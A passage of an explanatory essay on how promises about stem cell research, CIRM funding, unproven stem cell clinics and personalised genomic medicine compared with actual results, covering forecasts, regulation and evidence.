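More than half of the lower total came from the health savings, and without them the measure would not have paid for itself. Baker and Deal called a 1% saving modest, but it required treatments that worked, reached patients and cost less than the care they replaced. All three of their scenarios, including the most cautious, "limited therapeutic success", assumed that the research would produce some therapy within 35 years. They did not estimate the probability of any of the three.

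The campaign used the results of a study led by a Stanford economist but left out its caveats. The study reported that some respected researchers thought therapies possible "within the next several years", but that most were still unproven. Supporters wrote in the official voter guide that the study projected that new treatments could "REDUCE CALIFORNIANS' HEALTH CARE COSTS BY BILLIONS". Klein told PBS that new taxes and patent revenue would "pay back the taxpayers".

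The measure passed with 59.1% of the vote, about 7 million to 4.9 million, according to UC Law SF's *Stem Cell Research. Funding. Bonds. Initiative Constitutional Amendment and Statute* (2004).

The forecast began to lose credibility within a year. Capitol Weekly's *Stem cell's shell game?* (2005) reported that the royalty figures appeared nowhere in the law, which offered the state only an opportunity to share in royalties. Richard Gilbert, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated a financial return closer to $18 million. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell reality check*, he says the research could be good for Californians but probably won't make them much money. Reynolds's *Whichever Way the Wind Blows* (2007) collected Baker's later remarks. Baker called the forecast "one possible version of how things might happen" and said, "we knew we were working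 for people who wanted to pass this thing". In 2007 he co-wrote a paper which said that predicting particular benefits "would amount to little more than speculation", and that stem cell therapies might even raise health spending. Reynolds belonged to a group critical of the programme, but Baker's remarks are damaging even without his commentary.

### What newspapers led people to expect

The promises continued after the vote, well beyond California. Kalina Kamenova and Caulfield read 307 reports on turning stem cell research into treatments, published between 2010 and 2013 in major newspapers in Canada, the United States and Britain. According to Medical Xpress' *Media portray unrealistic timelines for stem cell therapies* (2015), 69% of the stories that cited a timeline said that therapies would arrive within five to ten years or sooner. Scientists were the dominant voice on timing in these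 stories. Kamenova noted that a drug takes about twelve years on average to get from the laboratory to the market, and most of the stem cell trials were still small safety tests.

Newspapers also gave readers a misleading idea of which treatments were on the way. Bubela, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Is belief larger than fact*, used a program to count how many of 13,249 newspaper articles on stem cell therapy, and how many of 3,404 registered clinical trial descriptions, mentioned each cell type and disease. The articles were mostly about embryonic cells and neurological conditions, such as Parkinson's disease and spinal injury. Most of the trials used blood stem cells, often to treat cancer, as doctors had for decades. The researchers judged 639 of the trials to be new uses of stem cells. Of these, 69 were for neurological conditions, and only one of those used embryonic cells. The California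 company Geron started that trial in October 2010 for people with spinal cord injuries and stopped it a year later after treating four.

Bubela and colleagues used newspaper coverage as a stand-in for public expectations and did not poll anyone. An article can also mention a disease without promising a cure. Still, their comparison helps explain why patients with neurological diseases might have thought treatment was close, and why commercial clinics found customers for unproven treatments. The researchers thought patients and political supporters would probably become "disappointed and disillusioned".

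Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University announced in *Science* in 2004 and 2005 that he had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, including cells matched to particular patients. His university concluded that he had fabricated the results, and the journal retracted both papers in January 2006. CIRM still awarded its first grants that year. Stem cell research suffered much less from this scandal than gene therapy did after Jesse Gelsinger's death, even though Hwang's misconduct was worse. The likely reasons are that the patient-matched cells did not exist and so had harmed nobody, that Californian scientists had no part in the fraud, and that the state had already committed its money.

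### The results

| | Forecast by Baker and Deal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties to the state | $10–19 million by 2018, $537 million–$1.1 billion by 2039 | First payment, of $190,345.87, in early 2018 |
| State health savings on six conditions | $382–764 million by 2018, $3.4–6.9 billion by 2039 | No approved therapy until 2026, and that one treats none of the six |
| Work created by CIRM's own spending | 47,000 job-years by 2018 | More than 56,000 full-time-equivalent jobs by June 2025, by CIRM's count |

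The jobs forecast may have come true, if CIRM counts jobs the same way the forecast did. It was the easiest forecast to meet, because spending the money would create jobs whether or not any treatment worked.

The first royalty cheque came from City of Hope, a Los Angeles cancer centre that had received $5.2 million from CIRM in 2012 to work on a therapy for brain cancer. City of Hope had licensed some of the resulting inventions to Mustang Bio. In California Stem Cell Report's *Less Than a Drop in the Bucket* (2018), Bernard Munos of the think tank FasterCures calculates that the cheque was 0.02% of the $1.1 billion that voters had been promised. His comparison is a little unfair, because Baker and Deal expected almost all the royalties to come after 2018, but the cheque was still only 1% to 2% of what they had expected by that year.

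CIRM told California Stem Cell Report that nobody had expected revenue sharing to repay the $3 billion, and that few companies would have accepted the money on terms strict enough to do so. The first claim matches the forecast, in which royalties covered at most a fifth of the cost. But Klein had told voters that patent revenue, new taxes and health savings would together repay them, and the health savings have not materialized either.

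Research has gone further than the finances suggest. By March 2026 CIRM had supported 119 clinical trials, and more than 4,300 people had taken part by mid-2025, according to CIRM's *Annual Report* (2025). The first was Geron's spinal injury trial, which CIRM helped fund in 2011. But these trials may not lead to treatments, since about 90% of conventional drug candidates fail during testing.

CIRM's best results came from children with an inherited immune deficiency called ADA-SCID, which leaves them at risk of dying from minor infections. Donald Kohn's team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) treats it with a gene therapy. Capitol Weekly reported in 2024 that all 62 patients were alive after a median of 7.5 years, and that the treatment had lastingly restored the immune systems of 96%. The FDA has not approved the therapy, so doctors can't prescribe it. Orchard Therapeutics,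 which held the licence, dropped it in favour of therapies it expected to be more profitable, and refused requests to supply it to more than 20 children outside a trial. In 2024 CIRM gave Kohn another $15 million to help get it to market.

On 26 March 2026, more than 21 years after the vote, Kresladi became the first therapy that CIRM had helped to fund to win FDA approval. The therapy, from Rocket Pharmaceuticals, treats severe LAD-I, a rare disorder in which white blood cells can't fight infection. According to CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026), the agency spent about $5.9 million on the UCLA site of an international trial. All nine children in the trial, six of them treated at UCLA, were alive a year later.

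These are cures, or close to it, but they are far from what the campaign advertised. Both are gene therapies that use the patient's own blood stem cells, so they build more on marrow transplants than on work with embryonic cells. They also treat very rare diseases. Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy* estimates that Kresladi has only several hundred potential patients worldwide, whereas Baker and Deal's royalty forecast assumed products with sales of about $3 billion.

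### The second vote

CIRM had nearly spent its first $3 billion by 2020, and supporters asked voters for another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14. Their official case, in the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 14*, closely followed the one made in 2004. Supporters again wrote that nearly half of families could benefit, and that a yes vote could save "the life of someone you love". They cited 92 "FDA-approved clinical trials", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for approved treatments. They also listed FDA-approved drugs for two blood cancers as successes, though CIRM would later describe Kresladi as the first approved therapy to come from its funding. Presumably they were counting drugs that drew on earlier CIRM-supported research. Opponents wrote of "failed promises" and objected to new debt during the pandemic.

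Proposition 14 passed with 51% of the vote, compared with 59% for the first measure. Zimmer reports in *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency* that $1.5 billion of the new money is for neurological diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which had received heavy newspaper coverage but led to few trials.

Broken promises may explain only part of the eight-point fall. Some voters surely did feel let down, and Jeff Sheehy, who had served on CIRM's board since 2004, opposed the new measure partly because the agency had not funded a therapy that had reached the market. But President Obama had lifted Bush's restrictions in 2009, which removed the original reason for a state programme, and some people had also used the 2004 vote to reject Bush's policy. The second measure asked for almost twice as much money, at a time of high unemployment. Two election results can't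 separate these causes, and a survey asking voters for their reasons would be much better evidence. Capitol Weekly also describes the agency as virtually unknown to voters, so few could have held broken promises against it.

The result is better evidence against a stronger claim, that overselling makes the public withdraw its money. A majority of voters gave CIRM more money than it had received the first time, sixteen years after a campaign that promised too much and before any therapy it had financed was on the market. They may have done so because they still believed the promises, valued the research itself, or had forgotten what the first campaign said.

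### The research base

CIRM's defenders now talk less about royalties and more about what the money built. Jennifer Doudna has said the agency's most significant contribution is a "robust infrastructure for stem cell research." CIRM has helped train more than 4,600 interns and fellows and set up nine specialist clinics. It also reports that projects it funded later attracted $24.4 billion in investment. When California Stem Cell Report covered the first royalty cheque, a reader named Loring predicted in a comment that the state would be to regenerative medicine what Seattle had been to Microsoft.

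The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute at the University of Southern California, made an economic version of the case in 2019. Its researchers estimated that cutting new cases of diabetes in California by 10% would be worth $60 billion to residents, so speeding up one discovery of that size even slightly would justify the whole investment. The arithmetic is fine, and this is a reasonable way to think about research, where a few successes make up for many failures. But the argument assumes the breakthrough, much as the 2004 forecast did, and is not evidence that CIRM has sped one up.

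Critics reply that this isn't what the campaign promised. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society compared the state to someone who lends $3,000 on a promise of good work and $1,000 back. In her comparison, the borrower still hasn't finished the work years later, and offers twenty cents while asking for thousands more. Another commenter answered Loring that stem cells had so far been "much more sizzle than steak" as a business. It is also hard to credit CIRM with the later investment, since some of these projects would have found money elsewhere. Opponents of Proposition 14 wrote that the NIH was already spending $1.5 billion a year on the same type of research.

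The critics' strongest complaint is about the board. The campaign had promised that it would be independent, which did not depend on scientific results, but the law filled it with people from the institutions most likely to apply for grants. The five largest recipients have had seats since the beginning and have together received $1.8 billion. Members can't vote on awards to their own institutions, but they can help design the funding rounds. CIRM paid $700,000 for an outside review, which the Institute of Medicine published in 2013. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review panel, said that the board members "make proposals to themselves, essentially". The agency has adopted few of the panel's recommendations.

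The ADA-SCID therapy is probably the defenders' best evidence. The treatment worked, but a company abandoned it because too few children needed it, and public money kept it going. Voters might well have agreed to pay for that if asked, though it would have made a less exciting advertisement.

By spring 2026 CIRM had awarded $5.03 billion of its $7.7 billion (Lewis 2026, *FY 26-27 Research Budget*). In June it approved a research budget of $662 million, its largest ever. At that rate the money will run out within a few years, and CIRM will have to go back to the voters, possibly as early as 2028. It has already begun a publicity campaign that a headline in David Jensen's *CIRM Future* describes as an attempt to build "Hope, Trust and 'Awe'".

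## What happened when clinics sold stem cells before the evidence was in?

Researchers funded by CIRM had to test their treatments in trials before anyone could sell them. Over the same years, a growing number of American clinics skipped that step and sold stem cells directly to patients. A clinic typically takes fat or bone marrow from a patient, separates out a mixture that includes some stem cells, and injects it into a sore joint, the bloodstream or another part of the body. Other clinics buy cells taken from donated umbilical cords and placentas. The FDA has approved stem cell treatments for some blood diseases and cancers, but most of what the clinics sell is experimental.

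In 2016 the bioethicist Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist at the University of California, Davis, searched the internet for American businesses advertising stem cell treatments. They found 351 businesses with 570 clinics. Turner counted 432 businesses with 716 clinics in a 2018 paper, and 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics in 2021. Some of the increase may come from more thorough searching, but that alone is unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold rise in clinics in five years. The counts don't measure how many people the clinics treat. According to the Baker Institute's *Making Stem Cell Interventions and Advertisements Safer and More Effective in Texas*, the clinics advertise treatments for orthopaedic, neurological and autoimmune conditions, among others.

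### Three patients in Florida

In 2017 Ajay Kuriyan, Thomas Albini and their colleagues described three women who were customers of these clinics in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The women were between 72 and 88 and had macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Each paid a Florida clinic $5,000. Staff took fat from each woman's abdomen, used enzymes to release cells from it, mixed the cells with plasma from her blood and injected the mixture into both her eyes on the same day. The women soon suffered bleeding and detached retinas. Before the injections their eyesight ranged from 20/30, which is nearly normal, to 20/200, the American threshold for legal blindness. A year later it ranged from 20/200 to no perception of light.

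A careful researcher would have treated one eye first, so that a patient who reacted badly would still have the other. But two of the women thought they were dealing with careful researchers. They had found the treatment on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of medical studies, where the company had listed it as a study. The register's staff did not judge whether listed studies were safe or scientifically sound, and many patients had no way of knowing that. The clinic's consent form did not mention a trial.

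Nobody at the register had exaggerated anything. The company used a public institution's credibility to sell an untested procedure, and it didn't need the institution's help to do so. Three cases can't show how often such treatments cause harm, and clinics that don't run proper trials don't collect the data needed to find out.

### The FDA and the courts

The FDA lets hospitals transplant human tissue without drug approval if they process it only minimally and it does the same job in its new place. Surgeons can also remove a patient's tissue and put it back in the same operation without approval. Many clinics claimed that these exemptions covered them.

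In August 2017 the FDA sent a letter to US Stem Cell, the Florida company whose clinic had treated the three women. The next day its agents seized five vials of live smallpox vaccine in California, where a company was mixing the vaccine with stem cells from fat and injecting the mixture into cancer patients, as Grens reported in *FDA Goes After Two Stem Cell Clinics*. That November the agency published guidance that interpreted the exemptions narrowly but gave sellers of lower-risk products time to comply. Citeline's *Cell Therapy Enforcement Discretion Ending* put this grace period at more than three years, up to 31 May 2021. The number of clinics nearly quadrupled between Turner's second and third counts, and most of that interval fell within the grace period. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA sends untitled letter to Illinois firm over unapproved stem cell treatments*, counted more than a dozen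 "untitled letters", a milder form of warning, in 2020 and 2021. So few letters could hardly deter an industry of more than a thousand firms.

The government also sued two businesses in 2018, US Stem Cell in Florida and the California Stem Cell Treatment Center. Both separated cells from a patient's fat and injected them back the same day. They argued that the cells belonged to the patient and that returning them was surgery. In June 2019 a federal judge in Florida ruled that US Stem Cell's product was a drug, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. In August 2022 the judge in the California case, Jesus Bernal, concluded that the treatments were not "drugs" under federal law, according to Medtech Insight's *US FDA's Stem Cell Clinic Enforcement Takes A Hit*.

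For two years, a procedure that was illegal for a clinic in Florida was legal for one in California. An appeals court reversed Bernal's decision in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' case in October 2025. The appeals courts now agree, but each court's decision binds only the states in its region, and the Supreme Court's refusal does not endorse their rulings. The FDA took seven years to establish that it could regulate these businesses.

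### States that loosened the rules

By the time the FDA won, several states had begun to let doctors sell the treatments without its approval. Texas passed a law in 2017 to give people with chronic or terminal illnesses more access to experimental stem cells, and Nevada and Utah passed theirs in 2023 and 2024. At least four more states have acted since the start of 2025.

| State | Date | What the law allows | Main conditions |
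|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | In force 1 July 2025 | Unapproved stem cell treatments for orthopaedics, wound care and pain | Cells from accredited facilities registered with the FDA; a notice in every advertisement; signed consent |
| Montana | Passed in 2025 | Almost any drug that has completed a first safety trial | The clinic must have a state licence |
| Tennessee | Enacted 26 May 2026 | Unapproved stem cell and regenerative treatments within the doctor's usual field | Cells from compliant facilities; a notice in advertisements; signed consent; reports of harm |
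| Wyoming | In force 1 July 2026 | Treatment with certain cells from the patient's own body | Approval by an ethics board, or a first safety trial; a registered doctor; signed consent |

The Montana entry comes from Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State*. State officials were still drafting the detailed rules in spring 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026).

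Supporters present these laws as protection for patients, and the conditions do offer some. The Florida Legislature's *Stem cell therapy* (2025) requires advertisements to state that the FDA hasn't approved the treatment, in type as large as the biggest in the advertisement. Because the law covers only three fields of medicine, it does not permit the eye injections that blinded the women in 2015. But doctors must state the "anticipated results" on the consent form, and nobody knows what these are for a treatment without good trials. The law doesn't require anyone to record how patients fare afterwards, so it won't produce the missing evidence. Tennessee does better on this point. BillTrack50's *TN SB2586* (2026) lists a duty to tell manufacturers and licensing authorities about harm, and encouragement for doctors to join registries that track results.

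The Wyoming Legislature's *Stem Cell Freedom Act* (2026) protects doctors more than the others do. The state medical board can't take away a registered doctor's licence merely for recommending or performing the therapy, if the doctor meets medical standards of care. Wyoming also relies on ethics boards to screen the treatments. In *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026), a post on his blog The Niche, Knoepfler objects that some of these boards will approve ethically or legally doubtful work by clinics.

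One reason legislators gave was hope for the technology. Florida's law opens by recognising the "significant potential" of stem cell therapies. The Tennessee House passed its bill unanimously, and the sponsor, Chris Hurt, called stem cell therapy "a lifeline for many in our state" (Tennessee House Republicans, *Rep. Chris Hurt passes bill to establish framework for stem cell therapy*, 2026). Eric Barlow, a veterinarian and state senator who sponsored Wyoming's bill, complained that federal approval was too slow for medical innovation. Lawmakers who believe the treatments work can see an agency that asks for trials as an obstacle.

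Many supporters were also motivated by a belief in "medical freedom", the idea that patients should be able to choose treatments without the government's permission. The laws in Florida, Tennessee and Wyoming exclude cells from aborted foetuses, which let conservative legislators support stem cells without reopening the dispute over embryos.

After Jesse Gelsinger's death, officials had only tightened the rules on gene therapy. The difference may be partly that gene therapy had no satisfied customers to defend it in 1999, while stem cell clinics had thousands of paying customers by 2025, along with doctors whose income depended on them. Patients with bad knees often improve for a while whatever the treatment, so many of those customers would sincerely have thought the stem cells had worked.

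Arizona's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2026, by 16 votes to 13 in the Senate, but the governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed it. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1214*, she objected that the bill would encourage costly treatments that federal law forbids and get around clear rules for approval. India moved in the opposite direction from the American states. Its government announced in September 2026 that doctors may offer stem cell therapy as routine care only for conditions on an official list, according to IANS's *Govt issues advisory to regulate stem cell therapy* (2026).

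### Federal officials in 2025 and 2026

A state can't legalize what federal law forbids. Barlow hoped to avoid this problem by limiting his bill to the patient's own cells. "A cell from your body is not a drug used in your body," he told Cowboy State Daily (*Wyoming Lawmakers Move To Bypass FDA On Stem Cell Treatments*, 2026). The California and Florida clinics had made much the same argument and lost, though neither appeals court's rulings bind courts in Wyoming.

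The state laws have effect only as far as the FDA allows. Business2Community reported that the agency took no specific action against Nevada's and Utah's laws, and that a challenge to Florida's looked even less likely under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before he took office, Kennedy promised to end what he called the FDA's war on stem cells, and he has said that he received an unproven stem cell treatment. According to the National Law Review, he asked people from the industry at a meeting in June 2025 which regulations they would like him to remove, but it reported no formal change of policy by then.

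The FDA nevertheless continued to send warnings. Knoepfler was "somewhat pleasantly surprised" by three that he described in The Niche's *Celularity & 2 other perinatal biologics firms get FDA warnings* (2025), though he expected the agency to soften in 2026. The FDA's *Dynamic Stem Cell Therapy* (2026) is a February 2026 warning letter to a Nevada clinic that was advertising umbilical cord cells. Nevada's permissive law evidently did not stop the FDA from acting. *R3 Medical Companies* (2026) is another warning letter, which the agency sent to an Arizona company in August.

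Kennedy's promises have therefore changed enforcement less than clinics hoped or critics feared, but this may not last. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor resigned effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, report that Sara Brenner will run the agency next. A commissioner who wanted to help the clinics could have the FDA stop sending letters, which would not require a change in the law.

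### A "cure for paralysis" in Brazil

Early enthusiasm can still create demand within months. In 2025, videos spread online showing Brazilians with spinal cord injuries moving voluntarily after treatment with polylaminin. Polylaminin is a laboratory-made form of a natural protein, not a stem cell product, and researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro hope it will help nerve fibres grow across an injury. The videos drew tens of millions of views, often with captions describing a Brazilian cure for paralysis.

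In *Lost in translation* (Araujo, 2026), Abelardo Araujo, a neurologist at the same university, examined the evidence. The only human data came from eight patients, in results the researchers released in 2024 without peer review. Two patients died soon after treatment, and the researchers attributed the deaths to the patients' underlying condition. Five of the six survivors regained some feeling or movement below the injury. In other groups of patients with equally severe injuries, between 5% and 20% recovered to some extent within a year without the drug. The survivors' recovery rate was much higher, but the study had no comparison group, and its patients may have been more likely to recover than most or may have benefited from surgery. The result was a good reason to run a proper trial.

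In January 2026 Brazil's drug regulator approved a small trial to test whether polylaminin is safe. Many news reports treated the approval as proof that polylaminin worked. Patients' associations got many enquiries, doctors received requests for injections outside approved studies, and people with old injuries travelled to Brazil for treatment, some of them to unregulated providers. Araujo gives no figures for any of this, so the scale is uncertain.

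His review also shows that conventional medicine can make the same mistake as the clinics. In 1990 a trial of the steroid methylprednisolone found no significant benefit across its 487 patients with spinal injuries. The researchers then saw better recovery among patients treated within eight hours, a group they hadn't planned to analyse separately. Journalists reported it as the first treatment for spinal cord injury, and doctors in ordinary hospitals, who had more authority than any clinic, used it for more than two decades. Researchers later pooled 16 studies and found no gain in movement and about twice the odds of bleeding in the stomach or gut.

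### Did researchers' optimism sell the treatments?

Critics often blame the clinics' success partly on scientists who exaggerated. Trinh and Turner argue that exaggeration creates favorable conditions for deceptive advertising and outright fraud. This is plausible, because a clinic that sells "stem cells" benefits from decades of news coverage it did not pay for, and newspapers were promising therapies within five to ten years while the clinics multiplied. But Trinh and Turner assert this connection without measuring it, and Bubela and colleagues did not ask patients about it.

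Knoepfler's evidence is closer to direct observation. In The Niche's *Stem cells for stroke hype awardee 10 years ago* (2026), he returns to the Stanford stroke trial behind the *Washington Post*'s "stunned" headline. He writes that for years after that story, stroke patients who thought the cells might cure them contacted him. A later, better trial of the same cells in stroke patients missed its goals, and the developers stopped the work, though Japan has conditionally approved the cells for brain injury. His account shows that some readers believed the headline, but not how many of them went on to pay a clinic.

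The Florida cases give the clearest evidence of how individual patients reached a seller, but a government register, rather than a scientist's promise, misled two of the women. In Brazil, the enquiries and journeys came after the videos, and it is hard to think of another cause for the sudden interest in polylaminin. Brazil is therefore the best evidence for a direct link between hype and patients seeking treatment, even without figures.

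The link between researchers' optimism and the clinics' business is weaker for American clinics as a whole. Newspapers focused on embryonic cells and neurological diseases, but much of what the clinics sell is adult cells for sore joints and pain. Someone with a painful knee may have heard about the treatment from a friend or a famous athlete. The FDA's long grace period also gave clinics a reason to open, regardless of what scientists were saying. Researchers' optimism probably did more to make the term "stem cells" attractive to customers than to sell any particular treatment. Someone could test this by asking several hundred clinic customers where they first heard of the therapy and what they believed about it when they paid.

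## What became of the promise of personalised medicine?

Companies that sold genetic tests to the public also went beyond the evidence, and they could build on a promise from the White House. On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome alongside Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, and Craig Venter, who led its rival, Celera Genomics. Clinton predicted in *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (White House, 2000) that genome science would "revolutionize" the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases".

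Clinton added that "in coming years" doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. Venter spoke of "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero within the lifetimes of people in the room. Both claims are hard to disprove, because Clinton gave no date and Venter claimed only a potential, which could exist even if it were never fulfilled.

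Supporters of personalised medicine, which they later renamed precision medicine, hoped that a patient's DNA would guide prevention as well as treatment.

### Collins's dated forecasts

At the press briefing that followed, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs would start. Venter answered that nobody could predict which diseases would come first. Collins said that within 10 years people would be able to find out which common illnesses they were at increased genetic risk of getting, and that in perhaps 15 or 20 years they would see "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (White House, 2000).

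Collins also made written forecasts for 2010 and 2020 with McKusick and Jegalian, in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*. *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) reprinted six forecasts for 2010 from one of his old slides, and he judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats". Much of the evidence on the 2020 forecasts, including a good part of the evidence against them, comes from a paper he co-wrote, *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021).

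| Collins's forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Met, though tests for common diseases predicted them weakly |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | 2010 | Met, for example by frequent screening of people with an inherited risk of colon cancer |
| Many family doctors starting to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Doubtful |
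| Genetic testing of IVF embryos widely available, and its limits fiercely debated | 2010 | Met |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Mostly met: a 2008 law covers health insurance and jobs, but not life insurance |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2010 | Met |
| Genetic tests guiding the choice of many drugs as standard practice | 2020 | Missed: common in cancer, but only a few US medical centres used inherited variants in this way |
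| New gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | Largely missed: most successes were in rare diseases and cancer |
| A molecular profile of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Missed: doctors profiled only certain cancers |
| A "complete transformation" of treatment | 2015–2020 | Missed |

Collins's verdict on the 2010 list is fair for most of the items, but the forecasts were easy to meet. Several required only that something be available, and a test can be available without being much use. He admitted in the same article that the Human Genome Project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals", which makes his claim about family doctors look generous. The 2020 forecasts, which were about what doctors would do for ordinary patients, did much worse.

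Other forecasts from the time were bolder. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions* reports that Collins expected an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2024. A list of predictions for 2020 in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's archive of the project included a rise in the number of drugs from about 500 to at least 3,000. That would have taken about 125 new drugs a year, and the FDA approved fewer than half that many in its best year of the period.

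Collins pushed back the date as it approached. In 2010 he told reporters that most of the revolution "lies ahead in the next 10 to 20 years", according to HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10*. By 2021 he and Denny were predicting that in 2030 genome sequencing would be routine and a whole genome would cost $20. His explanation in 2010 was that people always overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. He may be right about genomics, but anyone whose forecast is late could give the same explanation.

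Some people doubted the dates from the start. In a 1999 lecture, Collins described a patient's visit to the doctor in 2010. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US public health agency, called the scenario optimistic and pointed out that there was little investment in the studies needed to make it happen. Collins was more careful in his article with McKusick and Jegalian than when speaking. The article often used "likely" and warned that finding the genes behind common diseases would be hard.

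### Why a genome predicts common diseases weakly

Researchers could find the genes, but there were far more of them than expected. A rare disease such as cystic fibrosis comes from faults in a single gene, so a test for those faults is very informative. By contrast, researchers around 2001 expected five to ten genes, and perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes, according to Collins, McKusick and Jegalian. Twenty years later, Denny and Collins wrote that conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure can involve thousands of places in the genome.

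Many of these variants have an odds ratio below 1.01. If 10% of people without such a variant develop a disease, an odds ratio of 1.01 means that about 10.1% of people with it do. Hardly anyone would change their diet over that difference, and a doctor would have no reason to advise it.

Geneticists first noticed the problem when the genetic variants they found explained far less than studies of relatives had led them to expect. Heritability is the share of the variation between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes, and studies of relatives put it at about 80% for height. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, researchers who compared the DNA of more than 180,000 people found 180 places in the genome that affect height, but together these explained just over 10% of the variation, and none explained more than 0.11%. Finding every common variant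 with a similar-sized effect would have raised the total to only about 16%. The unexplained part of the 80% became known as the "missing heritability". *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009) examined the same problem for diseases.

Researchers have now found most of the missing heritability. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people in Britain. Across 34 traits and diseases, the variants they detected accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from studies of relatives. These variants explained 71% of the variation in height between people and 40% of the variation in underlying risk of type 2 diabetes. Much of the missing heritability came from common variants whose effects were too small for earlier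 studies to detect individually.

This settles most of the scientific puzzle but doesn't vindicate the forecasts. The 40% for diabetes is an upper limit on how well anyone could predict the disease by adding up the effects of those variants, and real tests do worse because they have to estimate thousands of tiny effects separately. The limit is often low, too. Heritability averaged 28% across the 34 traits, and The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* notes that two other methods, using data from Iceland and from customers of the testing company 23andMe, also give about 30%. Most of the variation comes from other sources, including how people live.

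### The genomic bubble

In 2011 the geneticist James Evans and three co-authors, one of them Caulfield, published "Deflating the Genomic Bubble" in *Science*. They expected genomics to improve medicine eventually, but warned that exaggerated expectations could undermine the field's legitimacy, threaten its support and send money to the wrong places. They also doubted that telling people about their genetic risks would change their behaviour much, given that people already know smoking is bad for them.

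In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, the physiologist Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth checked the assumptions in Collins's 1999 lecture. Collins had imagined a young smoker who was shocked into quitting when he learned that his genes made lung cancer six times as likely. Joyner and Paneth found that nobody had since discovered a gene with so large an effect on lung cancer. Smoking itself raises the risk 20 to 100 times, which had evidently not persuaded the smoker to quit. They also cited a review of 18 studies which found that telling people their genetic risks did not change their behaviour.

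Joyner and Paneth found the results for treatment little better. Trials showed no benefit from using genetic tests to set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in the wrong amount. In a randomised trial, cancer drugs matched to the DNA of patients' tumours did no better than conventional treatment. By contrast, a pill combining aspirin, a statin and a blood pressure drug, the same for everyone, had worked against heart disease. Joyner and Paneth could find no effect of the Human Genome Project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health.

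Supporters of precision medicine respond to critics by pointing to particular drugs. After Joyner made his case in the *New York Times* in 2015, a letter in reply, reproduced by the Genetic Literacy Project, cited Xalkori, which helps the roughly 5% of patients with non-small-cell lung cancer whose tumours have a mutation in the ALK gene. Later drugs work much better. In a trial reported in 2024, 60% of such patients taking lorlatinib were alive after five years without their cancer having grown, compared with 8% of those taking Xalkori.

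Several of the best results came after Joyner and Paneth wrote. They dismissed the new cystic fibrosis drugs as having modest effects at huge cost. Later in 2019 the FDA approved Trikafta, a combination that substantially improves breathing and suits about 90% of patients, though it is still very expensive. They also complained that genome-wide studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people, had not filled the drug industry's pipeline. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Such studies had drawn researchers' attention to its target, a gene called BCL11A. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his own mutation.

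These successes are evidence against the claim that genomics has delivered little, but they mostly don't address the criticism of its prediction of common diseases. Life expectancy is a harsh test for treatments that help a few thousand people, because even a complete cure for a rare disease would barely change it. But Collins had forecast a lifespan of 90 and Clinton had talked about most human diseases, so Joyner and Paneth were holding the field to its own promises.

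### Why the money kept coming

Disappointment was public by 2010. Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, reported in the *New York Times* that the main goal of the $3 billion Human Genome Project remained "largely elusive". Yet the field's funding grew. In 2015 President Obama announced a Precision Medicine Initiative and asked for $215 million to start it. The next year Congress promised about $1.5 billion over ten years for its centrepiece, All of Us, a study that aims to follow a million Americans. Collins also prospered, becoming director of the NIH in 2009 and staying for twelve years under three presidents.

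The All of Us budget fell from $541 million in 2023 to $357 million in 2024 as the extra funding from the 2016 law ran down. There is little sign that Congress cut it because of the forecasts made in 2000. Governments elsewhere are still making new forecasts. In June 2025 British ministers said that every newborn baby in England would have its DNA sequenced within ten years.

One reason for the patience is that the Human Genome Project kept the promises it could control. Collins told the White House audience that it had met every milestone on time or early, and the cost of sequencing DNA then fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. Collins and his colleagues had spent years and some $50 million finding the cystic fibrosis gene, but by 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could find it in a few days. Scientists had a very useful tool even though patients had few cures, and politicians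 could point to that tool to defend the spending.

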